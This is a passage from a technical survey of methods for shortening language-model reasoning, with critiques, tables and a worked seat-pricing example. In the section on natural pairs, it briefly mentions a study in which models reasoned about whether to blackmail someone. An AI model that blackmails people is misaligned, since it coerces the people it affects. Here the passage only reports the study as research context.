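SmartThinker gives extra protection to steps that contain words such as "but" or "however". This protection grows with the share of sampled responses that got the question wrong. Adding it raised the score in the researchers' tests from 73.4% to 74.9% and lengthened responses by 5%, which suggests that the removal test had undervalued some useful steps. However, the list of protected words also includes "so", "therefore" and "okay", so steps that don't check anything can be protected too.

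The score in these tests is the share of problems the model solved at least once in five or ten attempts, averaged over six math datasets. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained each model on its own shortest correct responses. They did the same for the baselines below, so only the reinforcement learning differs.

| Starting model | Baseline | Baseline result | SmartThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
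| DeepSeek 1.5B | Alpha-0.1 (penalty on total length) | 65.5%, 3,991 tokens | 65.8%, 3,651 tokens |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | L1-Max | 63.6%, 2,460 tokens | 66.7%, 2,370 tokens |
| DeepSeek 7B | GRPO without a length penalty | 73.7%, 3,687 tokens | 75.3%, 3,367 tokens |

The original DeepSeek 7B model scored 71.5% with 4,987 tokens, so preparation and ordinary GRPO account for much of the improvement. Counting a problem as solved after one success in several attempts can also hide a loss of accuracy. On that measure, SmartThinker left DeepScaleR's score almost unchanged, but majority-vote accuracy fell from 57.5% to 55.4%.

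The tests also stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, which favors models that write less. On GPQA Diamond, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 34.3% to 44.4%, but the unmodified model had scored 47.5% in Tan and colleagues' test, where it could write more. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from finishing before the cap rather than from better scientific reasoning.

### What the proof assumes

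SmartThinker also offers a proof that step-level control preserves more of the useful reasoning than a global penalty does at the same total length.

Suppose a response has two steps of 100 tokens each. Each token is worth 0.9 in the first step and 0.1 in the second, so the response is worth 100 in total. A global penalty that removes 40 tokens takes 20 from each step, leaving a value of 80 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.1 = 80. A step-level penalty proportional to 1 minus the token value takes 4 tokens from the first step and 36 from the second, leaving 96 × 0.9 + 64 × 0.1 = 92.8.

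The general proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the step-level total can never be lower. It depends on several assumptions:

- The method knows the true value of every step.
- Values add up, so cutting one step doesn't affect the value of another.
- Every token in a step is worth the same, so removing a tenth of the step removes a tenth of its value.
- Training shortens each step in proportion to its penalty, and both methods end at the same total length.

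Real arguments violate at least the second and third assumptions. Steps 3 to 5 of the hall problem can't be done without the figure of 324 seats, and deleting the two digits "24" harms the argument far more than deleting two words around them. The proof shows that good estimates would help, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are good.

### Following what later steps use

A step can be essential even if writing it doesn't immediately make the answer more likely. For example, the model might begin the hall problem by noting that $15 is $10 plus $5, which doesn't make the answer more likely until step 4 uses it for the multiplication. Two methods try to handle such cases by building a graph of the finished reasoning, with an arrow from each step to the steps that use it.

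*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the reasoning text at words such as "Wait", "Then" and "So". A second language model reads the pieces in order and builds a graph from them. It adds each piece as a new node or merges it into an existing one, and connects new nodes to the earlier ones they rely on. It labels each node as progress if it moves the solution forward, or as review if it checks or restates something.

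Pruning removes a review node if fewer than two later nodes depend on it, directly or indirectly, or if it lies in the last tenth of the graph. It never removes progress nodes, so the note about $15 stays if the model labels it as progress. Pruning would remove the check in the hall problem, because only the final answer could depend on it.

A check that finds the $3,420 error might survive pruning, since the corrected income, the corrected profit and the answer all depend on it. But if the labeling model puts the whole correction inside the review node, only the answer depends on that node, so pruning deletes the correction.

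Yuan and colleagues pruned 3,335 solutions at a total cost of $20. The average solution shrank from 6,468 tokens to 4,439. Its node count fell from 27.8 to 15.6, mostly because review nodes dropped from 16.8 to 4.5. To see what pruning had lost, they gave a DeepSeek 7B model 1,000 of the solutions and asked for the answers. The model was correct 98.95% of the time with the full reasoning, 93.7% with the pruned version and 73.6% with reasoning truncated to the same length.

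Pruning clearly beat truncation, but about one pruned solution in twenty no longer led to the right answer. The comparison may also overstate pruning's advantage. If truncation removed the ends of the solutions, which seems likely given its low score, it often removed the stated answer as well.

People checked whether 100 of the nodes were labeled correctly and whether each held a single step. About 90% of the review labels were right, so roughly one in ten nodes marked as removable may have advanced the reasoning. The check did not cover the arrows, which the first pruning rule depends on.

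The researchers trained models on the pruned solutions, then on pairs of more and less redundant responses, and finally with GRPO and a length penalty. On five sets of math problems, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%, and its response length fell from 8,134 tokens to 4,660. A baseline that used reinforcement learning with a penalty on total length reached 59.4% with 5,515 tokens. Because the graph method also uses a length penalty, we can't tell from this comparison how much the graph contributed.

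### Passing credit back from the answer

*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to adjust training directly. In its method, RECAP, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads each response without seeing the correct answer and labels three kinds of links between its steps. A support link means the later step needs the earlier one, a context link means the earlier step is helpful but not required, and a restatement link means the later step only repeats the earlier one.

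The method assigns the final answer a responsibility of 1 and passes it back to the steps the answer depends on. It then divides the amount each step received among the earlier steps used to derive it. Support links have a weight of 1, context links 0.5 or 0.75 depending on the model, and restatement links 0.

In the hall problem, the answer passes a score of 1 to step 5, which passes it to step 4. Step 4 needs both the number of tickets and the note that $15 is $10 plus $5, so step 3 and the note receive 0.5 each. Steps 2 and 1 also receive 0.5 each. If the answer relies only on step 5, the check receives nothing. The note therefore gets credit that a measure of immediate progress would miss, and how early it came doesn't matter. But the scores don't measure need alone, because steps 1 to 3 are just as necessary as step 4 and get half as much.

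A wrong step can also have high responsibility. If step 4 contains the mistake, step 5 still depends on it completely. RECAP therefore multiplies responsibility by a factor based on how much the step raised or lowered the probability of the correct answer. Steps that raised it get more credit when the response has a positive advantage, and steps that lowered it get a larger penalty when the advantage is negative.

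The software scales the results so that the average weight, w, is about 1, and uses them to adjust the GRPO advantage:

step advantage = (0.7 + 0.3 × w) × response advantage.

RECAP gives an unused step in a correct response 70% of the usual advantage and has no length penalty. Training therefore still reinforces the step, but less strongly than the steps around it.

Zhou and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 2,000 math problems. The table gives accuracy and average tokens.

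| Model | Test | Original | GRPO | LEASH (adaptive length penalty) | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 49.1%, 1,253 | 84.4%, 354 | 83.4%, 373 | 87.7%, 246 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH-500 | 44.6%, 1,684 | 72.2%, 641 | 72.1%, 654 | 74.2%, 524 |
| DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | 87.4%, 463 | 90.1%, 518 | 92.0%, 666 | 92.1%, 599 |
| DeepSeek 7B | MATH-500 | 84.7%, 2,488 | 82.3%, 1,347 | 88.5%, 1,983 | 87.4%, 1,513 |

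On Qwen2.5-Math, which has no thinking section, RECAP produced shorter, more accurate responses than GRPO. On the DeepSeek reasoning model, it produced shorter responses than the adaptive penalty but was slightly less accurate on MATH-500. Its responses on GSM8K were longer than the original model's.

The researchers then shuffled the responsibility scores within each response, which assigned them to the wrong steps. Qwen2.5-Math's responses stayed about the same length (340 tokens, compared with 352 before shuffling), but average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.1%. This is better evidence than a comparison with another length penalty, because only the match between scores and steps changed. But each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

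Three language models, used as judges, classified only about 5.5% of RECAP's steps as dead ends, compared with 20–25% of GRPO's. Part of that improvement may come from layout. RECAP splits steps at blank lines, and the number of steps fell by half while tokens fell by only 24%, so the average step became more than 50% longer. An unneeded calculation no longer counts as a dead end if it shares a paragraph with a useful one. Some reasoning did disappear, since the number of equations fell by 24.5% during training and the tokens per equation hardly changed.

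The labels are also imperfect. Haiku's labels matched the majority vote of three stronger models on 77% of possible links. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false links, was 83 out of 100 for support but 51 for restatement, the label meant to identify repetition. Labeling and scoring raised Qwen2.5-Math's time per training step from about 300 seconds to 510.

All four studies so far tested the same DeepSeek 7B model on MATH-500, but their results still aren't comparable.

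| Method | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SWAP | 93.0% → 93.6% | 3,743 → 1,573 |
| SmartThinker (best of five attempts) | 95.2% → 95.4% | 2,815 → 1,570 |
| Graph-based pruning | 89.2% → 88.8% | 3,065 → 2,080 |
| RECAP | 84.7% → 87.4% | 2,488 → 1,513 |

The three single-attempt baselines differ by more than 8 points, probably because of different length limits and scoring programs. This gap is larger than any of the improvements.

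### Compressing a finished solution

*CtrlCoT* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines shorter wording with the removal of individual tokens. Rewording could shorten step 2 of the hall problem to "A quarter of 432 is 108, leaving 324", and token removal could then reduce it to "432 ÷ 4 = 108, 324 left". The method is designed to identify which words can be removed, but it doesn't measure whether the answer depends on a step.

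A language model first writes each solution at four levels of detail, and the software keeps the versions with correct answers. A token-removal program then shortens the briefest version. A general-purpose program may delete numbers and operators, so the researchers first trained theirs on math solutions that GPT-4 had shortened. A second model learns from the results to write short solutions in fluent text. Its correct solutions become training examples for the final model, with each solution's length stated in the prompt.

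The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500. TokenSkip is an earlier method that only removes tokens, and truncation is a cap on length.

| Compression | TokenSkip | Truncation | CtrlCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50.4%, 326 tokens | 46.0%, 438 tokens | 58.0%, 226 tokens |
| Medium | 58.4%, 376 tokens | 55.6%, 483 tokens | 60.4%, 267 tokens |
| Mild | 64.2%, 437 tokens | 61.2%, 518 tokens | 68.8%, 429 tokens |

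CtrlCoT was best at every level, but strong compression still lowered the score by 13.2 points from the original model's 71.2%, which took 575 tokens. Simply prompting the model for shorter reasoning gave 71.0% with 514 tokens. The original solutions were already much shorter than a reasoning model's and probably contained few unnecessary checks, so heavy compression had to remove useful material.

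Accuracy depended on which tokens were kept. When Fan and colleagues replaced the math-trained removal program with the general-purpose one, accuracy under strong compression fell from 58.0% to 52.0% at about the same length. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, a 14-billion-parameter model lost only 2.4 points while using 56% fewer tokens.

### Predictability as a guide

Zeng and colleagues judge tokens by how predictable they are. Their method scores each token in a response by taking the log probability the model gave it, subtracting the response's average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then selects the stretches of text with the highest total scores and treats their tokens as core. The calculation doesn't require a correct answer or a second model.

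In one response, two early uses of "Wait" scored +0.47 and +0.22 and began useful corrections. Two later ones scored −3.87 and −4.13, and the last reopened a step that the model had already confirmed, which used about 700 tokens. The same word can therefore have very different scores, but four uses in one response are too few to establish that the scores track usefulness.

Two variants of GRPO use core tokens. The first penalizes non-core tokens when a correct response exceeds a length limit. The second also raises the advantage of core tokens. The table gives average accuracy and token count on four sets of math problems.

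| Model | Original | Penalty on other tokens | Penalty and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 40.7%, 5,890 | 42.3%, 2,023 | 36.3%, 1,806 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 59.6%, 4,741 | 56.1%, 1,698 | 55.9%, 1,993 |
| Phi 4B | 59.6%, 5,515 | 62.0%, 2,919 | 62.6%, 2,992 |
| Qwen 8B | 61.9%, 6,252 | 62.7%, 1,476 | 68.3%, 2,313 |

The savings are large, but the tests capped responses at 8,192 tokens. The original 8B model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, so the cap must have cut off most of its responses there. The 6.4-point gain may come more from finishing responses than from reasoning better.

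Predictability is also an odd measure of whether a step is needed. When a model repeats a calculation it has just done, the repetition is easy to predict, so the unnecessary check in the hall problem could score higher than the original steps. A new idea that solves the problem may be hard to predict and therefore score low.

*Thinking Economically* uses nearly the same quantity in the opposite way. Its method, HAB, learns how to set step ranges by using examples in which a large model solves a question several times at different lengths. The correct solution with the fewest steps determines whether the category is short, medium or long. HAB then measures each step's perplexity, which is e raised to the negative average log probability of its tokens. If the typical token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and at 25% it is 4. HAB treats steps with high perplexity as difficult and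 learns to keep more of their tokens.

Zeng and colleagues protect text to which the model assigns high probability, while HAB protects text to which it assigns low probability. Both papers report good results on math problems. The methods use different units and training, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but low probability can evidently mean either confusion or a hard step that deserves more space.

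### Where the estimates are weakest

SWAP and SmartThinker rely on the trained model's own probabilities, which can rise even when a step adds nothing to the argument. In the hall problem, a remark that the profit is probably about $2,000 would make $2,040 more likely. If the model has seen the problem before, it may give the answer a high probability from the start, and then every step looks unnecessary. RECAP's graph avoids this flaw but depends on how another model interprets the text.

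Developers can use these scores only when they know the correct answer. Math problems have short answers that a program can check, and the methods above use mainly or entirely math problems for training. An essay or a legal argument has no single correct string whose probability a step could raise. The graph labels would still work in principle, but both graph methods also use correct answers elsewhere in training.

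It is harder to tell whether a check is needed, because its value lies in the errors it might find. Suppose a check finds an error in one solution out of 20. In the other 19, the answer was already right and no later step uses the check, so SWAP, SmartThinker's removal test and RECAP would all give it little or no credit.

The successful check has to receive enough credit to make up for the other checks, and SWAP's rule makes this difficult. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.6 before a slip, 0.1 after it and 0.9 after the check. The check raises ln(p) by 2.2, but SWAP credits it with only 0.41 because the rule measures the gain from the earlier peak of 0.6. The separate reward for a correct answer may still preserve checking where errors are common.

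Average accuracy can't show whether a model can still notice errors in its reasoning, especially on problems where it rarely makes any. A more direct test would be to insert a wrong figure into the model's reasoning, let it continue, and compare how often it notices the error before and after training.

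## Do correct answers depend on length or on what the steps say?

When a model writes out its reasoning, getting the correct answer depends mainly on what the steps say. If a reasoning model solves the same problem twice using the same plan, the longer response is usually no more accurate. Length alone can still help some large models when they can't write out any reasoning, since they answer better after a row of meaningless dots. Longer responses are also wrong more often, but probably mainly because hard questions and early mistakes make responses longer.

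### Two explanations of why written reasoning helps

One explanation is that the content of the steps matters because later steps use what earlier ones state. For example, once a model has written that a hall has 432 seats, it can reuse that number instead of working it out again. *Why think step by step?* (2023) offers a theoretical reason why this helps. Training text often connects closely related facts but seldom connects distant ones, so a model can link distant facts more accurately by going through the ones in between. In the paper's experiments, intermediate steps helped only when the training data had this local structure.

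According to the computation explanation, each token helps by giving the model another forward pass before it answers, whatever the token is. If this were the only way tokens helped, a string of dots would work as well as written-out arithmetic, and semantically aware length control would have little advantage over counting tokens.

The explanations based on length and on content overlap, since a model has to compute something to write a useful step. In *Time-for-Accuracy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues treat a limit on steps as a limit on sequential computation, but to measure how much computation a chain achieves, they delete steps and see which were necessary. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) adds that useful tokens need not mean the same thing to the model as to a reader.

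### Longer and shorter responses with the same plan

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled many responses to the same question from each of 25 models. They then paired a shorter response with one from the same model that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers masked. In the hall problem, the 200-token solution and the 400-token solution with a check would make such a pair.

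The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the longer responses were on MATH-500, with confidence intervals in parentheses. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judging independently.

| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Non-reasoning models | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

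The original judge's column pools 23 of the models, including 13 in the middle row. For that group, the interval excludes any gain from length and any loss greater than one point. The DeepSeek models gained slightly, but models that other developers trained from the same base with the same recipe did not. Wang and Reid therefore attribute the gain to the specific weights DeepSeek released.

They also say that the pattern doesn't depend on the judge. That is true of the reasoning models, but with a different judge, the result for non-reasoning models changed from a slight gain to a loss. On GSM8K, where they tested about 13 models, longer responses helped two non-reasoning models, Mistral-7B by 7.9 points and Qwen3-0.6B by 4.6. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also gained 4.6 points.

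Wang and Reid then had a language model label what the longer responses added, without telling it which responses were correct. In every group of models, restatement and elaboration were no more common when the longer response was correct than when it was wrong. In the DeepSeek models, verifying steps and substituting results back into the problem were both more common when the longer response was correct. For the other reasoning models, this was also true of verifying. Two analyses of word frequencies, which used no language model, gave similar results.

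### What natural pairs can and cannot show

To study length, many researchers rewrite a model's reasoning or cut it short. Rewriting produces text the model would be unlikely to write. In a pilot test, Wang and Reid used the speculative decoding described earlier to offer models 335 long rewrites as drafts, and the models rejected the first token of every one.

Experiments that insert unnatural text into a model's reasoning can miss a real effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences that the model had generated at that point.

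Truncation has a different problem because it both shortens the reasoning and removes its ending, so either change could cause a loss of accuracy. Natural pairs avoid both problems because the model wrote each response itself, from beginning to end.

But natural pairs don't isolate length completely. A response may be longer because the model had difficulty carrying out the plan. Such responses would be less accurate to begin with, which could hide a benefit from the extra tokens. The same-plan rule also excludes cases where the model used the extra tokens to find a better approach. The near-zero result therefore applies to elaborating on a plan and provides little evidence about whether to keep looking for another one.

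### Padding a solution with empty text

Wang and Reid also ran experiments that used artificial text for tighter control. In one, they gave six models worked solutions to GSM8K problems that stopped before the final result, and asked for the answer. Even solutions averaging 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly. They then padded these short solutions to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning, and compared them with 139-word versions that explained the same steps more fully.

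| Model | Gain from padding the short version | Further gain from real reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Wang and Reid write that padding provided none of the benefit of real reasoning. Padding did help Mistral-7B, but real reasoning helped it far more. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points, so the models were using the content of the steps. In another test, shortening a model's own reasoning from 300 words to about 27 while keeping its calculations did not detectably reduce accuracy.

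Longer wording helped modestly in Wang and Reid's main rewriting experiment, which covered four models and eight sets of problems. They used two methods to check that the short and long versions contained the same reasoning. The longer version did better in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and problem set according to at least one method, typically by 1 to 4 points. This count is generous because a gain under either method qualifies. Where both methods could be used, they agreed on a gain in only 12 of 20 combinations.

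With every number masked, the longer version's advantage roughly tripled. Wang and Reid see this as evidence that good prose helps, but masking also removes more from the short version. "18 × 24 = 432" loses almost all its content, while a sentence about rows and seats still describes the problem. The result supports the view that correct answers depend on what the steps say, but it doesn't show that ordinary reasoning should be wordier.

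*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) compared how extra computation and a written plan affect a diffusion language model's accuracy. On GSM8K, doubling the number of refinement steps raised accuracy by 3.7 points, while giving the model a plan raised it by 11.6. On MATH-500, doubling the steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while the plan raised it by 6.0. Another model wrote the plans, so some of the gain may reflect that model's ability.

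### When meaningless tokens help

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and Merrill, 2024) showed that small models could use a row of dots to solve two algorithmic tasks they otherwise failed, but only after special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found a similar effect in much larger models without such training. The researchers put dots, numbers in counting order or letters between the question and the answer, and allowed no written reasoning.

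| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find the last letter of a name after looking it up | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The models were calculating while they processed the filler dots. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the internal results stored at the dots with those from a different system of equations, the answer changed in 34.7% of cases. In 6.4%, the model gave the answer to the other system.

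Filler before the question didn't help, scrambled sequences helped less, and the gains leveled off and then shrank as the filler got longer. Another very large model, Qwen3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

These results don't contradict Wang and Reid's, because Brauer and colleagues added filler where the model would otherwise have written nothing, while Wang and Reid padded a solution that already contained the steps.

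Dots also can't do everything that written steps do. A model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. Dots give the model more room to calculate in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of dependent calculations. When the model writes "432", the output of its last layer becomes input to the first, so the next calculation can use all the layers again. Brauer and colleagues' measurements fit this account, since the intermediate results appeared in the same order across the layers with dots as without filler, but spread over more positions.

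A length-control program that removes only empty phrases could still remove some computation, because text can be useful even when it has no meaningful content. However, Wang and Reid's 27-word summaries suggest that the loss is small when the calculations remain.

### Abandoned attempts as a sign of error

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, looked for a better predictor of correctness than length. They collected 16 responses from each of ten models to 300 competition math problems and 198 science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each chain of thought into a graph and marked the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The measure is

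failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned attempts ÷ all steps.

Suppose a model solving the hall problem spends three steps assuming that every seat sells, abandons that assumption, and then solves the problem in five more steps. Its failed-step fraction is 3 ÷ 8, or about 38%.

To rule out differences in difficulty, Feng and colleagues compared each response only with others to the same question. A lower failed-step fraction went with higher accuracy for all ten models, in both math and science. Shorter responses and less reviewing also went with higher accuracy for most models, but less consistently. Claude 3.7's math responses, however, were more accurate when they contained more reviewing.

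Feng and colleagues also generated 64 responses to each AIME 2025 problem and chose the one with the lowest fraction of steps in abandoned attempts. This raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 points compared with choosing at random. The result shows only that the fraction is a useful predictor, although the researchers call it causal evidence. Choosing responses with fewer abandoned steps would raise accuracy even if those steps were only a sign of difficulty and did no harm themselves.

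Their editing experiment is a better test of whether abandoned attempts do harm. They took 80 incorrect responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, stopped each one after an abandoned attempt, and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the attempt removed or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

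| Model and attempt | Attempt kept | Removed | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts continue to influence a model after it abandons them. That is plausible, but every response in this test had ended in a wrong answer, so removing almost any part of the reasoning might have helped. Deleting equally long stretches without abandoned attempts would have been a useful control.

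In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated different kinds of failure. They studied Qwen3-8B on logic grids, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks, where a program can check whether a line of reasoning could still reach a solution. They compared responses of the same length on the same task.

| What the model did | Odds ratio for a wrong answer | Typical share of tokens spent as a result |
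|---|---|---|
| Abandoned an approach that could still work | 1.07 | 20.8% |
| Derived a result again | 0.98 | 0.3% |
| Recorded the wrong outcome for a check | 1.70 | 0.4% |
| Derived a result that its earlier results did not allow | 2.90 | 2.6% |
| Gave an answer that its own results or the task contradicted | 10.12 | 4.9% |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If 20% of comparable responses without a given failure are wrong, a ratio of 2.90 means that about 42% of responses with it are wrong.

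Abandoning a promising approach wasted many tokens but was barely associated with wrong answers. The association was much stronger for unsupported steps, which used few tokens. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of the disallowed results.

This doesn't refute Feng and colleagues, whose fraction also counts approaches that were wrong. Comparing responses of equal length would also hide any harm abandoned attempts cause by lengthening responses. Under a token limit, the wasted tokens can leave too few to reach an answer. Responses that ran out of tokens had spent a larger share on approaches that could no longer succeed.

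### Why length can predict errors without causing them

Length is a good warning sign of a wrong answer. Given one right and one wrong response, Li and colleagues could identify the wrong one 86% of the time using only length and task type. But length may not cause the errors, since several things can make a response both long and wrong.

Task difficulty and early mistakes can both make reasoning longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, note that models reason longer on the kinds of tasks that take people longer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that errors in a small DeepSeek model often began early and then spread through locally consistent steps. Such an error lengthens the reasoning if the model eventually notices a contradiction and starts retrying.

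Wang and Reid's pairs support this explanation. Length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 across Qwen3-4B's ordinary responses, but almost no correlation when Wang and Reid compared responses with the same plan. So even if long responses are often wrong, a lower token limit wouldn't necessarily make them right. It may only stop the model before it recovers from a mistake.

### Which sentences change the answer

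Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the influence of individual sentences in 20 responses from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The responses covered ten math problems that the model solved only some of the time, and averaged 144 sentences. Bogdan and colleagues used two tests, each with 100 samples per sentence:

- **Forced answers.** They interrupted the model before and after a sentence, made it answer at once, and compared the answers. Calculations changed the answers most.
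- **Resampling.** They let the model continue reasoning, either with the original sentence or with one that had a different meaning. Plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, changed the final answers most.

Routine self-checks had little influence in the resampling test. The high ranking of plans and doubt also held for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning was leading to 20 until its thirteenth sentence, which introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first. After that sentence, the model was much more likely to reach the correct answer, 19, if it could continue. Forcing an answer at that point didn't reveal the improvement, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

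Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, criticize the resampling measure for showing how much the answers change but not whether they move toward the answer of interest. They instead used 50 continuations per step to measure how much each step changed the model's chance of reaching its original answer. Only 1.8% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's non-thinking responses clearly changed that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

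These steps are hard to recognize from their wording. In one response, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup had no effect, while a similar sentence about the coordinates of a point raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues trained models to find such steps, but in correct responses only 8–29% of the steps these models ranked highest were influential. This is a serious problem for methods that ask a language model to decide which steps to keep.

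The other 98% of steps may still be necessary. If a model would almost always calculate 18 × 24 at some point, writing that step barely changes its chance of success, even though the solution depends on it. Similarly, Macar and colleagues found that when they removed a plan, the model tended to write it again later. Removing the plan had a large effect only when they prevented the model from rewriting it.

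### What different kinds of cuts put at risk

A forced close is most likely to do damage when it interrupts a calculation, the kind of step that mattered most in Bogdan and colleagues' forced-answer test. The worst time to force a close is probably just after the model has changed its approach, when it has rejected the old result but doesn't have a new one. A stopping rule based on trial answers may detect no progress at that point and end the reasoning too soon.

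Deleting steps or penalizing them in training puts short statements of plans and doubt at greater risk of removal. These statements take up few tokens but can determine the rest of the reasoning. A penalty on words such as "Wait" directly discourages some of them.

Restatements are safer to remove, and so is checking that continues after the model has reached its final answer. *APR* (2026) reports that models often keep verifying an answer without revising it, even when it is wrong. Cutting that checking saves tokens without changing the answer, as long as the model would not have revised it later.

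## How is the right reasoning length judged?

Researchers judge the right reasoning length by at least four standards, which can give very different lengths for the same question. Accuracy often rises and then falls as the responses to a question get longer, but that pattern is weak evidence that the extra tokens cause the drop. The best length also depends on how much a correct answer is worth to the user, which a developer can't learn from the question alone.

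### Four standards

The simplest standard is the length of the shortest correct response that the model produces with at least some minimum probability, which *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) defines as the optimal length. Finding it would require the probability of every possible response, so they sample eight responses for each problem during training, and the target is the length of the shortest correct one. If none is correct, the target is the average length of the eight.

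Another standard is the length at which the model is most likely to be right. *SmartThinker* (the March 2026 method, not the step-level one) estimates it from a similar group of samples. It assumes that the lengths of all responses to a question follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and that the lengths of the correct ones follow another with mean μ₂ and variance σ₂². By Bayes' rule,

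P(correct, given the length) = P(correct) × p(length, given correct) ÷ p(length).

Accuracy therefore peaks at the length where correct responses are most overrepresented. If the correct responses vary less in length than the whole group, that length is

best length = (σ₁² × μ₂ − σ₂² × μ₁) ÷ (σ₁² − σ₂²).

A third standard is the earliest point in a single response after which the answer no longer changes. Trial answers can locate this point only in hindsight, because confirming that the answer never changed again requires the rest of the reasoning. Stopping there would leave the final answer the same, whether it was right or wrong.

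The fourth standard takes account of what the user pays:

net value = value of a correct answer × accuracy − price per token × average tokens.

### Ten answers to one question

The following invented example applies all four standards to ten responses from one model to the same question.

| Response | Tokens | Result | Answer stops changing at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | Correct | 100 |
| B | 400 | Wrong | 200 |
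| C | 600 | Wrong | 500 |
| D | 700 | Wrong | 400 |
| E | 800 | Correct | 600 |
| F | 900 | Correct | 600 |
| G | 1,000 | Correct | 700 |
| H | 2,100 | Correct | 1,700 |
| I | 2,500 | Wrong | 900 |
| J | 2,800 | Wrong | 1,300 |

The shortest correct response has 200 tokens. For the SmartThinker formula, all ten responses have a mean of 1,200 and a variance of 760,000, and the correct ones have a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 380,000. The best length is then

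(760,000 × 1,000 − 380,000 × 1,200) ÷ 380,000 = 800 tokens.

The settled-answer standard sets a separate length for each response. For the correct responses, this length ranges from 100 to 1,700 tokens, with a median of 600. Stopping all ten responses at their respective lengths would save 42% of the tokens without changing any answer.

For the fourth standard, suppose the user pays $50 per million tokens and can set a hard cap. A cap of 1,000 tokens gives four correct answers out of ten at an average cost of 3.8 cents per response. A cap of 2,100 tokens gives five out of ten at 5.45 cents. If a correct answer is worth 15 cents, the lower cap has the higher net value per response, 2.2 cents against 2.05. If a correct answer is worth $1, the higher cap is better, at 44.55 cents against 36.2.

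Response A could be a lucky guess. Without it, the length of the shortest correct response would rise from 200 to 800 tokens, and SmartThinker's estimate would rise from 800 to about 1,130. The shortest-correct standard changes more because it depends on Response A alone. Lucky guesses are common when a question has few possible answers. If a model guessed eight times on a question with four options, at least one guess would be right about 90% of the time. Guessing is much less of a problem with the math questions that Yi and colleagues used for training, which seldom have so few possible answers.

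### From a target to a reward

A poor target does more damage when training rewards the model for matching it. Yi and colleagues use GRPO with the reward

reward = α × C − 0.001 × |tokens − target|,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α at 1 and a target of 200 tokens, response H earns −0.9 and the wrong response B earns −0.2. The average for the group is −0.5, so training would discourage the correct answer and reinforce the wrong one. With α at 2, the setting for their 7-billion-parameter model, H scores slightly above the average and B slightly below.

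SmartThinker penalizes only correct responses that are longer than its target, and it scales the penalty so that no correct response gets a negative advantage. In this example, H's advantage would be exactly zero. The size of the penalty depends on the share of wrong responses, so when every response to an easy question is correct, the penalty disappears. Training on such questions therefore doesn't directly teach a model that uses 901 tokens on 2 + 3 to be shorter, and any improvement has to carry over from harder questions.

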